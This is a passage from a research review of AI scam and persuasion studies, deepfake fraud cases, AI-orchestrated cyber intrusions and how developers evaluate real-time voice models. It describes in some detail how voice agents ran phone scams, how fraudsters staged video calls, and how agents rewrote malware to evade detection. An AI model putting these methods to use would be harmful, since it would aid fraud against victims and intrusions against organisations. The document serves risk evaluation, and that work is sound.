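In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024) tested whether a voice agent could carry out the practical steps of a phone scam while it talked. They connected the live voice version of GPT-4o to a web browser and played a gullible victim themselves. They counted an attempt as successful only if the result, such as a completed bank transfer, appeared on the real website.

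The agent succeeded in 9 of 25 attempts (36%). Its success rate ranged from one in five for bank transfers to three in five for breaking into an email account. Successful calls averaged between 77 and 183 seconds, depending on the scam, and the bank transfer required 26 browser actions. For many of the scams, most failures came from misheard usernames or passwords, a problem that customer-service agents also have.

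Fang and colleagues stress that they did not test persuasion. They did not test the victim's patience either, since the victim stayed on the line while the agent retried failed steps. The 36% therefore measures technical competence in 2024. It would be lower with sceptical victims and probably higher with newer models.

In *ScamAgents*, Badhe (2025) studied scam conversations entirely in text. Five raters read 50 AI-written transcripts and 50 transcripts of real scam calls, and scored them from 1 to 5 for plausibility and persuasiveness. The AI transcripts averaged 3.4 for plausibility and 3.6 for persuasiveness, and the real ones 3.6 and 3.9. Badhe's system can turn its text into speech, but nobody in the study received a call. A rater has plenty of time, hears no awkward pauses and has nothing to lose, so these scores don't estimate how often a live call would work.

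Badhe also ran 300 conversations between AI models and scripted programs that played the victims. The models completed every planned step in 43% to 74% of conversations, depending on the model and the type of scam. Because the script fixed how the victim reacted, the completion rate mainly measures whether the models followed their plan without refusing or losing track of the conversation.

### Automated calls to 240 people

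Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, placed live calls with an ethics board's approval. ("Vishing" is phishing by voice.) Their system was a cascade built around GPT-4-Turbo. Each of the 240 participants played a secretary at an invented company and had a file of fictitious data. Each received three calls, and in one of them the caller tried to obtain the chief executive's direct number, a password or a social security number. Participants did not know that the callers were automated.

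Four groups of 60 people received increasingly explicit warnings:

| Instructions to the secretary | Disclosed sensitive data |
|---|---|
| Be professional | 77% |
| Don't give confidential information to unknown callers | 58% |
| The same, with examples of confidential information | 38% |
| The same, plus news that such callers had targeted the company before | 33% |

Overall, 124 people (52%) disclosed the data. Scam calls that succeeded lasted an average of 92 seconds.

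The average delay before a reply was 2.1 seconds or less in three-quarters of the calls. About 75% of participants noticed at least occasional delays, and some said faster replies would have made the caller more believable. But Figueiredo and colleagues did not vary the delay at random, so the trial can't show whether delays reduced disclosure.

There is some evidence that replying too early made the system less successful at getting passwords. To keep delays short, the system treated brief gaps in speech as the end of a turn. In 45 of the 720 calls, it interrupted people who were spelling out a password or number. Attempts to get a password failed more often when participants spelled words out, although only 15 of those 45 calls were scam attempts. A slower system might have obtained more passwords.

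After learning that the callers were automated, 82% of participants said they had recognised an AI immediately or after a few exchanges. This figure is probably too high, because people may overestimate in hindsight what they noticed, and listeners in *Can You Tell It's AI?* mistook monotone human recordings for AI. It still implies that at least 81 of the 124 people who disclosed data reported recognising an AI early on. Some may have recognised it only in a later call, but sounding artificial did not make the scam fail.

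The disclosure rate is a poor estimate of what would happen outside the experiment. Participants had agreed to answer the calls and were giving away invented data rather than their own, which probably raised the rate. On the other hand, the system had no information about its targets except their names, and current voice systems respond faster and reason better. The trial also had no human callers, so its results don't show whether the system was more or less effective than a person would have been. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend including a comparison group that works without AI.

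The clear advantage of automation is its low cost. Figueiredo and colleagues estimate that an attacker would pay about $0.39 per call. Even if only one real call in 100 succeeded, each success would cost about $39.

### A week of text messages

Some scams give a model plenty of time to reply. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), 22 people exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for a week, without knowing that one was an AI. The study allowed no calls or voice messages. The researchers delayed the AI's replies, sometimes by minutes, because instant answers would have looked suspicious.

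On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Ten people (46%) did so for the AI and four (18%) for the human. Participants also reported more emotional trust in the AI. The sample is small, and the two partners recommended different apps. The humans were university staff with six hours of training, so the AI might not compare as well with professional scammers. A real-time limit would add nothing to a test of this kind of scam, since the model can reason for minutes before each message.

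The same study drew on accounts from 145 people with inside knowledge of romance scams. They said that gangs hand the final stage, when the victim pays, to senior specialists. That stage requires improvisation and immediate responses to a victim's doubts. Building trust well over a week of messages therefore does not prove that a model could also handle the payment stage.

### Typed debates against experts

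The largest comparison of AI and human persuaders is also text-only. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the opinion studies, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for a median of 14 minutes with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again.

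The AI models changed opinions by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. They also beat debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Some of the debaters then received about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. They still lost. They drew level only when the researchers also made the AI write at human speed and length:

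| Persuader | Words per message | Delay | Change in opinion, compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 s | – |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 s | −4.2 points |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 s | −4.1 points |
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 s | −6.0 points |

The restriction changed both the delay and the length of the messages, so this comparison doesn't quite isolate the effect of delay. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to the number of factual claims it made, which fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12 under the restriction. If they are right, length probably mattered more than delay, because a 55-word message has little room for claims however quickly it arrives. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have to test long messages that arrive slowly and short ones that arrive at once.

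The unrestricted AI replied in under a second, so it had little time to reason before each message. Its advantage therefore did not depend on long reasoning, which models do not have time for in live use.

Speech would also limit how much the AI could say. At a normal speaking pace, a 294-word message would take about two minutes. The AI's side of an average conversation came to about 1,900 words, or nearly 13 minutes of speech, and few people would listen to a caller for that long without interrupting. The debaters would be faster in speech, since they took 95 seconds to type a message they could have said in about 22. A voice conversation would probably shrink the AI's lead over them, if the number of claims matters as much in speech as in writing.

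The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later. That matters to an election campaign but less to a scammer, who only needs the victim to comply for a few minutes.

### From opinions to actions

Hackenburg and colleagues also measured an action, donating to charity. After a typed conversation about Save the Children, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence, compared with a chat about something else. The fundraisers normally work by speaking to people, so typing may have put them at a disadvantage.

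*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared eight persuasion strategies and found little correlation (0.18) between their effects on people's opinions and on their behaviour. Giving people information about an issue was among the best ways to change their opinion but the worst way to get them to act, for example by signing a petition. With only eight strategies, the true correlation could be considerably higher. But if facts matter less for changing actions than for changing opinions, a scam caller who has time to present fewer facts is at little disadvantage.

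*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on public policy, finance and health. Participants either had a typed chat of at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro or read cards with one-sided information. The researchers varied the model's instructions but not its speed. In one condition they told it to use manipulative tactics, and in the other they gave it a hidden goal and told it not to deceive. They measured participants' beliefs and their willingness to act, including with money.

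The model influenced both beliefs and behaviour, but the results differed between topics and countries. How often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict its success. An offline test that only counts such tactics in transcripts could therefore misjudge a model's influence. DeepMind's own summary, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), warns that these laboratory results do not necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere, and leaves audio and video to later research.

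Letting people reply increases persuasion even in text. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), the same models were 41% to 52% more persuasive in a typed conversation than through a single written message. A test in which people only read finished text would miss this increase. But more contact does not always mean more influence. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) found that one openly persuasive conversation moved opinion about ten times as much as weeks with an assistant that argued covertly.

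### The same model in text and voice

OpenAI tested GPT-4o's persuasiveness in text and voice in 2024. The *GPT-4o system card* rates the persuasion risk as barely "medium" for text and "low" for voice. This does not show that voice was less persuasive, because the tests differed. The text test measured opinions on political topics and compared the model with professionally written articles, while the voice test measured which party people would support and compared the model with human speakers.

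The voice test, with more than 3,800 participants, included both recorded and live speech. Recordings of the AI were 78% as persuasive as recordings of a person, and live conversations with the AI were 65% as persuasive as live conversations with a person. The AI may have been less persuasive live than recorded, or people may be more persuasive when they can respond to each other. We can't tell which from these percentages because they have different baselines.

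Researchers have since shown that large randomised trials by phone are feasible. In *The Sound of Persuasion*, 4,300 people talked by phone with AI agents that tried to change their political views. The agents all had the same instructions, but some sounded male and others female. Overall, the two groups of agents were equally persuasive, but the female-sounding agents did worse when they argued for positions that clashed with gender stereotypes. How a message sounds can therefore change its effect, and evaluators could not detect this from transcripts alone.

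In the closest randomised comparison of text and voice, people used ChatGPT every day for four weeks, by text, with a neutral voice or with an expressive voice. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes the trial, and *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) covers its psychosocial effects. The trial did not measure persuasion, so neither paper can show whether someone would do what a voice told them to.

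### Does text overstate or understate live influence?

Text trials of political persuasion probably overstate how far AI would outperform people in a live conversation. The AI's main advantage in text was delivering far more information than a person could type, and speech removes much of that advantage. A warmer or more human medium may not make up for the loss. Hackenburg and colleagues cite large studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text.

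A scam caller can put the victim under time pressure. Participants in the typed debates could think for up to four minutes before replying, but someone who believes their bank is on the line may feel unable to pause for ten seconds, let alone check the story with a relative. A cloned voice could also exploit the victim's trust in someone they know, whereas the persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' trial were strangers. Neither tactic requires the model to reason well. GPT-4-Turbo, which did not reason at length, obtained data from a third of the most strongly warned participants. Voice models' large losses in mathematics are therefore weak evidence that they would fail at fraud.

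Tone, trust and pressure may thus matter more than the model's loss of thinking time, but no trial has compared their effects. Researchers could repeat the secretary experiment and randomly assign people to typed chat, a voice that replies promptly, the same voice with a few seconds of added delay, or a human caller. The trial would have to be larger than the original. It would need about 390 people per group for the conventional 80% chance of detecting a fall in disclosure from 52% to 42%, and about 650 for the 95% chance that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend when missing a real danger would be worse than a false alarm.

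## Reports of misuse: where live timing mattered

Offenders can plan a crime around their tools' weaknesses. In two well-documented types of video-call fraud, they played recordings and arranged the call so that nobody on screen had to respond. Romance scammers alter their faces live, but a person still does the talking. In computer intrusions, AI agents rarely need to react quickly, though working faster than human defenders helps them.

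### The Arup video call

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a London-based architecture and design firm, joined a video meeting with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. The South China Morning Post reported from a police briefing that everyone on screen except the employee was fake. Within a week, the employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about US$26 million). Police did not name the company, but Fortune (2024) reported in May that it was Arup.

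Police concluded that the fraudsters had prepared the meeting in advance. Baron Chan, an acting senior superintendent, said the videos were pre-recorded and involved no dialogue with the victim (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). The Hong Kong government's *Combating frauds involving deepfake*, a written reply to the legislature in June 2024, gives the same account. The fraudsters made the video from public footage of the officer, ended the meeting under a pretext and sent further payment instructions by text message.

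Some press details fit this version better than others. According to The Standard, the fake officer spent most of the call giving instructions and ended it in a hurry, which is consistent with a recording. But the newspaper also reported that the fraudsters held "one-to-one" video conferences with Hong Kong staff, which are hard to run without any interaction. China Daily (2024) reported that the fakes avoided extended exchanges, which does not rule out short ones.

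The police were also inferring the method. In a report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Chan said, "I believe the fraudster downloaded videos in advance". Police had made no arrests at the time and were still investigating in June. The group meeting was probably a recording, since the official account stayed the same for months and matches how the fake officer behaved. It remains unclear whether any of the one-to-one calls were live.

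A second fraud, in May 2024, followed the same plan. An employee of a trading company spent nearly 30 minutes in a video meeting with a fake finance chief, who ordered a transfer of almost HK$4 million. According to the Hong Kong government, police believe the fraudster altered public videos beforehand and played them during the meeting. A recording can apparently fool someone for half an hour if they expect to listen to a superior. But it can't respond to an unexpected request, so Hong Kong police advise people to ask the person on screen to turn their head.

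### A fake fault that hides a recording

North Korean hackers have made far more money from recordings. According to the FBI's *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers* (2026), they stole more than $400 million in cryptocurrency in 18 months with a scheme the bureau calls FaceStealer.

The hackers take over someone's messaging account and invite that person's contacts to a video meeting on a fake Zoom or Teams page. When a contact joins, the hackers play a real webcam recording of the account's owner, often alongside recordings of other people. They then send a chat message in the owner's name, saying that the others can't hear the contact properly, and suggest a fix that installs malicious software. Meanwhile, the page records the contact's webcam for use on the next victim.

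The supposed sound problem gets the software installed and explains why the people on screen don't respond to anything the contact says. The only live part is a typed chat, where few people would notice a half-minute pause. The FBI warns that the hackers have begun to add AI-generated videos of well-known industry figures, but the scheme still relies overwhelmingly on real recordings. An evaluator who tested only whether a model could sustain a live video conversation would learn little about this fraud.

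### Live faces with a person behind them

Other offenders do need to respond to their victims live. 404 Media's *The Age of Realtime Deepfake Fraud Is Here*, published in April 2025, describes footage of a Skype call between an elderly woman and an older man with a greying beard. The footage also shows the man's side of the call, where a young man sits in front of a laptop while software changes his face. He compliments her, she laughs, and he keeps talking. This is unusually good evidence of live alteration because it shows both the fraudster and the altered picture, though it does not show whether the woman sent any money.

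A year later, 404 Media tested Haotian AI, a live face-replacement program marketed to scammers. In *‘HELLO BOSS’*, a reporter spoke on a Teams call to a man whose face had been replaced with the reporter's, using a gaming laptop. The fake held up when the man pinched his cheek, covered his nose and stroked his chin. Covering the face had been the best way to expose fakes in the *GOTCHA* experiments of 2022. The demonstration shows that a scammer could buy software able to withstand such gestures, though a single test can't show how often the program fails.

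Agence France-Presse's *Fake Dubai prince scam* (2026) reports that fraudsters used live face replacement to pose as Prince Hamdan bin Mohammed of Dubai in romance scams. The live call may be a small part of the work in such scams. In *Four days to make victims fall in love*, Kinetz (2026) interviewed a man trafficked to a scam centre in Myanmar. On a typical shift he texted more than 100 people at once, using software built on American AI models, and he had four days to make each of them fall in love. If he spent 15 seconds on each message, a person would wait 25 minutes for the next one, leaving a model ample time to reason.

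Scammers use video calls once a victim wants proof that the person they are dealing with is real. According to Malwarebytes' *Scam compounds hiring “AI models” to seal the deal*, scam centres recruit people to make these calls with altered faces, and some handle dozens or even hundreds a day. *Deepfake Crypto Scams* (Stone, 2026) describes the same sequence in a ring that Hong Kong police broke up in October 2024. The ring texted victims while pretending to have the wrong number, then video-called them with an AI-generated face, and took more than $46 million.

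Real-time performance therefore mattered in these scams, but mainly the ability to change a picture quickly. In the Skype call and the Teams test, a person decided what to say, so a language model's poor live reasoning would not have protected the woman on Skype.

### Patient phases and contested phases of an intrusion

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to target about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

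Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds cases from December 2025 to August 2026. One concerns suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. Another concerns Chinese-speaking operators who used Claude to search for unknown flaws in security products. Together, the two reports give an idea of how long each phase takes and whether defenders can interfere:

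| Phase | Reported time | Can defenders interfere? |
|---|---|---|
| Searching security products for flaws (2026) | Continuous work, with over a dozen possible flaws in one month | No, the attackers work on their own copies |
| Finding a way into a target and exploring its systems (2025) | 1 to 4 hours, plus 2 to 10 minutes of human review | Yes, if they notice the activity |
| Going from one stolen developer key to full control of a cloud system (2026) | About 3 hours | Yes, by cancelling the key |
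| Extracting and sorting a database (2025) | 2 to 6 hours, plus 5 to 20 minutes of human review | Yes, by cutting off access |

Offline tests reproduce the search for flaws well because the search involves little time pressure. A failed attack on a laboratory copy alerts nobody, and the Chinese-speaking operators left the search running while they were away.

Even inside a victim's network, the 2025 attackers let the operation wait for several minutes while somebody read Claude's findings and decided whether to continue, so ten more seconds of reasoning before an action would seldom have made a difference. Accuracy was a bigger problem. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

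Once defenders notice an intruder, they may cancel passwords or disconnect machines, leaving the agent with outdated information about the network, as in the live games. Neither report describes an agent and defenders responding to each other's moves, so the cases provide little evidence about how well current agents would cope with an active opponent.

### Faster than the defenders

An agent that is too slow for a live game can still be much faster than a security team. An agent that takes ten seconds per action will fail most of the live games in Gym-Anything-RT, but it can carry out 1,080 actions in three hours. A team that discovers the intrusion the next morning will be too late to stop any of them.

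The earlier formula for outdated actions also applies to a whole intrusion. Suppose that defenders interrupt an attack at a random moment, on average *D* hours after it starts. An attacker who needs *T* hours finishes first with a probability of

e^(−T/D)

In an invented case where *D* is 8 hours, an agent that needs 3 hours succeeds in stealing the data 69% of the time. If it reasons twice as long at every step and needs 6 hours, its success rate falls to 47%. A human team that needs 24 hours succeeds only 5% of the time. A single slow answer barely affects the agent's chance of success here, but thousands of them together lower it substantially.

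Timing can thus make a model more dangerous than its offline score suggests. If the agent and the human team both always found a way in, a test that records only eventual success would give them the same score, even though the agent is faster. The offline success rate is still an upper bound on the agent's live success rate, since defenders who may interrupt the agent can't raise that rate.

Attackers also gain speed by running many agents in parallel. At its peak, the 2025 campaign sustained several operations per second, a rate Anthropic calls physically impossible for people. No single copy of the model has to work that fast. Riemer and colleagues showed that parallel copies can't make each other's observations more recent, but this hardly matters in a network that stays the same for hours. After detecting the campaign, Anthropic spent ten days mapping its full extent, banning accounts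 as it found them. This was the AI provider's investigation, so it doesn't show how quickly the victims responded.

In another 2026 case, speed helped a Russian espionage group get around defences. The group had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rewrite it until they no longer did. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers could now, "at least in theory", do this faster than defenders can develop and deploy new detection methods. It gives no times for either side, so the claim is plausible but unmeasured.

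Defenders can freeze some stolen funds before thieves launder them. Greig (2026) reports in *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* that after thieves stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, several platforms froze $2.7 billion (43%) of it. Security firms said that North Korea and others were using new automated methods to launder stolen funds. Automation doesn't have to involve a language model, but any delay by the thieves or the platforms could change how much money the platforms recovered.

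### Why the cases don't add up to a rate

These cases can show that a method worked, but not what share of fraud needs real-time performance, because nobody knows how many attempts there were or how most of them were carried out.

Hong Kong police recorded three deepfake frauds from the start of 2023 to May 2024, and believe two of them used prepared video meetings. These cases do not establish what share of all deepfake frauds are prepared. *Scam Situation in Hong Kong*, from the police's Anti-Deception Coordination Centre, counts 43,212 deception cases in 2025 alone, and some of those victims may never have realised that a face or voice was fake. The Hong Kong government said in July 2026 that police keep no figures on the use of AI in blackmail because they treat AI as a tool, not a category of crime.

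American figures have a similar weakness. According to Stone, people mentioned AI in 22,364 complaints to the FBI in 2025 and reported losses of almost $893 million in those cases. These figures include only cases in which the victim knew AI was involved, and they count a complaint about an AI-written advertisement the same as one about a live fake.

Prosecutors often leave the method vague, too. *Three Men Indicted Over Alleged $129 Million AI Fraud* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports on AI impersonations of executives and lawyers. *Romance Scammers Stole $9M From Elderly to Buy Jewels, Lamborghini* (Money Talks News, 2026) covers three people who admitted to a scheme that used "AI-driven video". In another romance case, *Ghanaian National Charged with Running Romance Scams* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Ohio) refers only to AI software used to assume false identities. Any of these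 frauds could have used live fakes, recordings or both.

Successful frauds are also more likely to become public than failed ones, since an employee who hangs up on a strange-sounding finance chief may not tell the police. Reports of intrusions may instead miss the most skilful attackers. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse, which leaves out everyone it failed to catch and everyone who used another company's model. It also describes its 2026 cases as notable rather than typical.

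Investigators could make future reports more useful by noting whether the person on screen ever answered an unexpected question. In the Arup case, knowing this about the one-to-one calls would settle most of the disagreement.

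## What developers and evaluators do about timing

In 2026, OpenAI and Google released several real-time voice models without publishing dangerous-capability scores for them. Both companies relied instead on tests of stronger models, or on those models' safeguards. They explain this choice but rarely state how long a tested model had to answer.

### GPT-4o: mostly tested in text

GPT-4o handles text, images and speech with one set of weights, so in 2024 OpenAI could test the same model in writing and by voice. It ran text tests in all four categories of severe risk it tracked at the time (cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy), but voice tests only for persuasion. OpenAI explained in a footnote that the medium depended on the risk.

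The text tests limited the number of attempts but not the time. In cybersecurity, the model had ten attempts at each of 172 hacking exercises, with up to 30 rounds of tool use per attempt. It solved 19% of the high-school exercises, none of the college ones and 1% of the professional ones.

For a test based on OpenAI's coding interview for researchers, the company reported a score of 95% by pass@100, which counts a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

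1 − (1 − p)^100

Even when *p* is 3%, this is 95%. As with best-of-N sampling, such a score is a poor guide to how good the model's first answer is.

The voice tests came closer to real use. The persuasion test included live conversations with people. OpenAI also worked with more than 100 outside red teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave. They began with single exchanges in an internal tool and ended with real-time conversations in the iPhone app.

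During this testing and its own tests, OpenAI saw signs that background noise, echoes and interruptions weakened the model's safety behaviour. The company calls the evidence anecdotal and gives no figures. Interruptions can only happen while the model is speaking, so a test that sends one finished prompt at a time would miss their effect.

For its automated safety tests, OpenAI converted written prompts to synthetic speech, played them to the model and graded a transcript of the reply. The model avoided unsafe answers 93% of the time in audio and 95% in text. Using clean speech instead of text therefore made little difference, but OpenAI acknowledges that synthetic prompts may not capture intonation, background noise or people talking over each other.

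### GPT-Live: safety tests with delegation

By July 2026, persuasion was no longer one of OpenAI's tracked categories, which the *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) lists as biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI had therefore stopped tracking the only severe risk it had tested in live speech in 2024 by the time it released its first full-duplex voice models. Red teamers tried scams and manipulation with GPT-Live, but OpenAI does not report how often they succeeded.

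OpenAI ran its content-safety tests, which check whether a model gives harmful answers, with delegation switched on, because customers would use the models that way. For the first set of prompts, OpenAI took real conversations that users had agreed to share and chose cases that the older Advanced Voice Mode had handled badly. It transcribed the audio, generated a reply from the new model and graded it. If the model received only the transcript, as this order suggests, it lacked the speaker's tone, pauses and background noise. For the second set, OpenAI wrote difficult prompts, converted them to speech and gave the model the audio.

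The GPT-Live models matched or outperformed their predecessors on most of these tests. GPT-Live-1's score for handling emotional reliance fell the most, from 0.88 to 0.82, but the decline was not statistically significant. The comparison favours the new models because OpenAI picked prompts on which the old ones did badly. OpenAI does not state how quickly the models had to reply in either test.

The product's safeguards check what the user and the model say in real time, and they can steer the reply, interrupt it or end the call. A filter can check a whole written answer before the user sees any of it, but in a spoken conversation the user may hear half of a dangerous instruction before the filter stops the rest. OpenAI publishes no figures on how fast these safeguards react.

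For severe risks, OpenAI makes a separate argument for each way the system could be dangerous:

- Its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews launches, judged that neither voice model could plausibly reach the "High" threshold in any tracked category without delegation.
- If a voice model delegates a question about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, the safeguards of the stronger model apply.
- The voice models cannot run code and have few tools of their own, which limits the cyber risk. OpenAI will review its cyber safeguards before it gives them more tools.
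- OpenAI did not run self-improvement tests, because the voice models did worse than GPT-5.5 Thinking on several tests of intelligence.

The content-safety tests therefore covered the complete product, while the assessment of severe risks covered only the voice models and relied on the text models' safeguards for the rest. This seems reasonable for self-improvement, since someone who wants a model to do AI research doesn't need a voice model. However, being weaker than GPT-5.5 Thinking is reassuring only if GPT-5.5 Thinking is itself below the threshold, a result the GPT-Live card doesn't repeat.

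### Google: relying on the most capable model

Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and since April 2026 it has also had lower "Tracked" levels for some risks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026) bases its safety assessment on a different model, Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode, which spends much longer reasoning. That model reached no Critical Capability Level. Flash Live is less capable, so Google DeepMind concluded that it was unlikely to reach one either.

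The company did test some of Flash Live's ordinary abilities through its live interface. It took a written benchmark on booking travel, converted the requests to speech and sent them through the Gemini Live API, which developers use for real-time conversations. Flash Live scored 90.8%. The situation in this benchmark does not change while the model works, so the test did not measure whether the model could keep up with events. It still shows that a developer can adapt an existing text test to a voice model with little more than a speech synthesiser.

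Google DeepMind changed the argument slightly in *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026). An earlier version for Live Translate had again relied on Gemini 3.1 Pro with Deep Think. The August version relies on tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most generally capable models at the time. Neither reached a tracked or critical level. Google DeepMind adds that its assessments found no meaningful new capabilities in the audio models that were relevant to those levels.

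Google's conclusion is easy to accept for the two transcription models, which only turn speech into text. It is harder to accept for Live Translate, which, according to Google DeepMind's *Live dialogue*, translates speech between more than 70 languages and preserves the speaker's intonation and pacing. A text model can translate the same sentences, but Live Translate could let a fraudster talk in real time to victims in a language the fraudster doesn't speak. A comparison of general ability could miss this difference. Google may still be right, because its thresholds concern harm on a much larger scale than most fraud.

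Google uses the same reasoning for models unrelated to live conversation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) applies the assessment of Gemini 3.7 Flash to its successor, a text-output model, because the newer model shows no material increase in the relevant abilities. The voice models' assessments therefore seem to follow a general policy on updates and smaller models rather than a decision about real-time use.

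The policy depends on voice models remaining less capable than the text models that Google tests, which may become harder to assume. In September, Ouyang and Jaganathan (2026) announced two live models in *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking*. Google DeepMind says the Extended Thinking version works on background tasks and hard questions while it talks. A model like this sacrifices less reasoning to reply quickly than earlier voice models did.

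### What triggers a new assessment

Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google assesses each new frontier model before its first outside release. A later version needs another full assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and Google also believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

To check the first condition, Google considers factors such as the model's origin, size, modality (the kinds of input and output it handles) and scores on general benchmarks. A change from text to speech can count. Google does not list response speed, so a model that became ten times faster without becoming more accurate might not trigger a new assessment, even though the added speed could help a scam caller more than a slightly higher score on a science test.

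The framework also commits Google to try to test the systems people are likely to build with a model. Testers should add suitable scaffolding and "inference compute", the computing power a model uses while it answers. An automated phone-fraud system could be one of these, so the framework allows a live test but doesn't require one.

None of Google's capability levels specifies how quickly a model must respond. The harmful manipulation level comes closest to requiring an interactive test. A model reaches that level if it can substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations "over the course of interactions". Typed chats satisfy this wording, and Google DeepMind used them in the nine manipulation studies described earlier. Google calls the level exploratory and expects it may change substantially.

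Speed does appear in the levels for AI research, but on a scale of months or years. A model reaches the first of these levels if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the higher level if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. An extra ten seconds before each answer would make little difference to whether a model reaches either level.

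### Reasons for the model, none for the clock

The companies explain which model they tested in more detail than how they timed the tests:

| Release | Basis for the severe-risk judgement | Reason for that basis | Timing of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2024 | GPT-4o in text; persuasion also by voice | The medium depends on the risk | Live for voice conversations; otherwise limits on attempts |
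| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro with Deep Think | Flash Live is less capable | Not stated |
| GPT-Live, July 2026 | Expert judgement, limited tools and the text models' safeguards | The voice models alone are too weak to reach "High" | Not stated |
| Gemini 3.5 Audio, August 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.7 Flash | No meaningful new relevant abilities | Not stated |

A company could use the upper-bound argument to justify leaving out live timing, but neither company does so in these documents. Google's argument sounds similar but compares two different models. For it to hold, the voice model must be weaker than the text model at the dangerous task in question, and a lower score on general benchmarks is only indirect evidence of that.

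The comparison with a stronger model also stops working once that model crosses a threshold, as Astra has in cybersecurity. A voice model weaker than Astra could be far below the "Critical" level or just below it, and OpenAI would need other evidence to tell which. As their best models cross more thresholds, companies will be able to use this shortcut for fewer risks.

### Budgets in tokens and hours

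Outside evaluators limit the resources a model can use on a task to control costs and to make models comparable with each other or with people, rather than to reproduce real-time conditions.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, tested GPT-4o on 86 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general research. OpenAI reports that METR compared the results with those of people given different amounts of time. METR's later "time horizon" measure is also based on human time. A model with a two-hour horizon has about a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, but the model itself may need ten minutes or a whole day. A longer horizon therefore does not show that a model can respond quickly.

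Time matters more directly in *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024), METR's test of AI research skills. It has seven tasks, such as making a program for graphics chips run faster. Sixty-one human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each, and the AI agents worked in the same environments. Whether people or AI did better depended on the time budget:

| Total time | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts |
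| 8 hours | The experts were slightly ahead |
| 32 hours, over several attempts | The experts scored twice as high as the best agent |

The agents could write and test ideas much faster than the experts, but they gained less from additional hours. An evaluator would have concluded from a two-hour test that AI was far ahead, and from a 32-hour test that the experts were. The agents used 2024 models, and the time budget at which people overtake AI has probably changed a lot since.

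Time pressure hurt the AI agents in the live games, but a shorter budget in RE-Bench improved their results relative to people's. The results differ because two hours is a very long time for a model that answers in seconds or minutes, and because the RE-Bench task doesn't change while the agent works, so the agent's information doesn't go out of date. RE-Bench shows how much a deadline can change a comparison with people, but it doesn't test whether a model can cope with a changing situation.

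The UK government's AI Security Institute often sets its limits in tokens. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) describes the institute's tests of models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks and defence. One test was a 32-step attack on a company network. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off.

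Giving a model a large token budget is good elicitation, because a determined attacker could buy the same number of tokens. But a token budget limits cost more than time. Two models with the same budget can finish hours apart if one generates tokens faster or does more of its work in parallel. Unlike the Token Clock, a token budget doesn't move the environment forward.

### Cyber ranges without defenders

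In the UK AI Security Institute's published tests from spring 2026, the cyber ranges had no active defenders to cancel stolen passwords or disconnect machines, and agents weren't penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. An agent could therefore spend a day on a step that would have exposed it within minutes on a defended network, and still get full credit.

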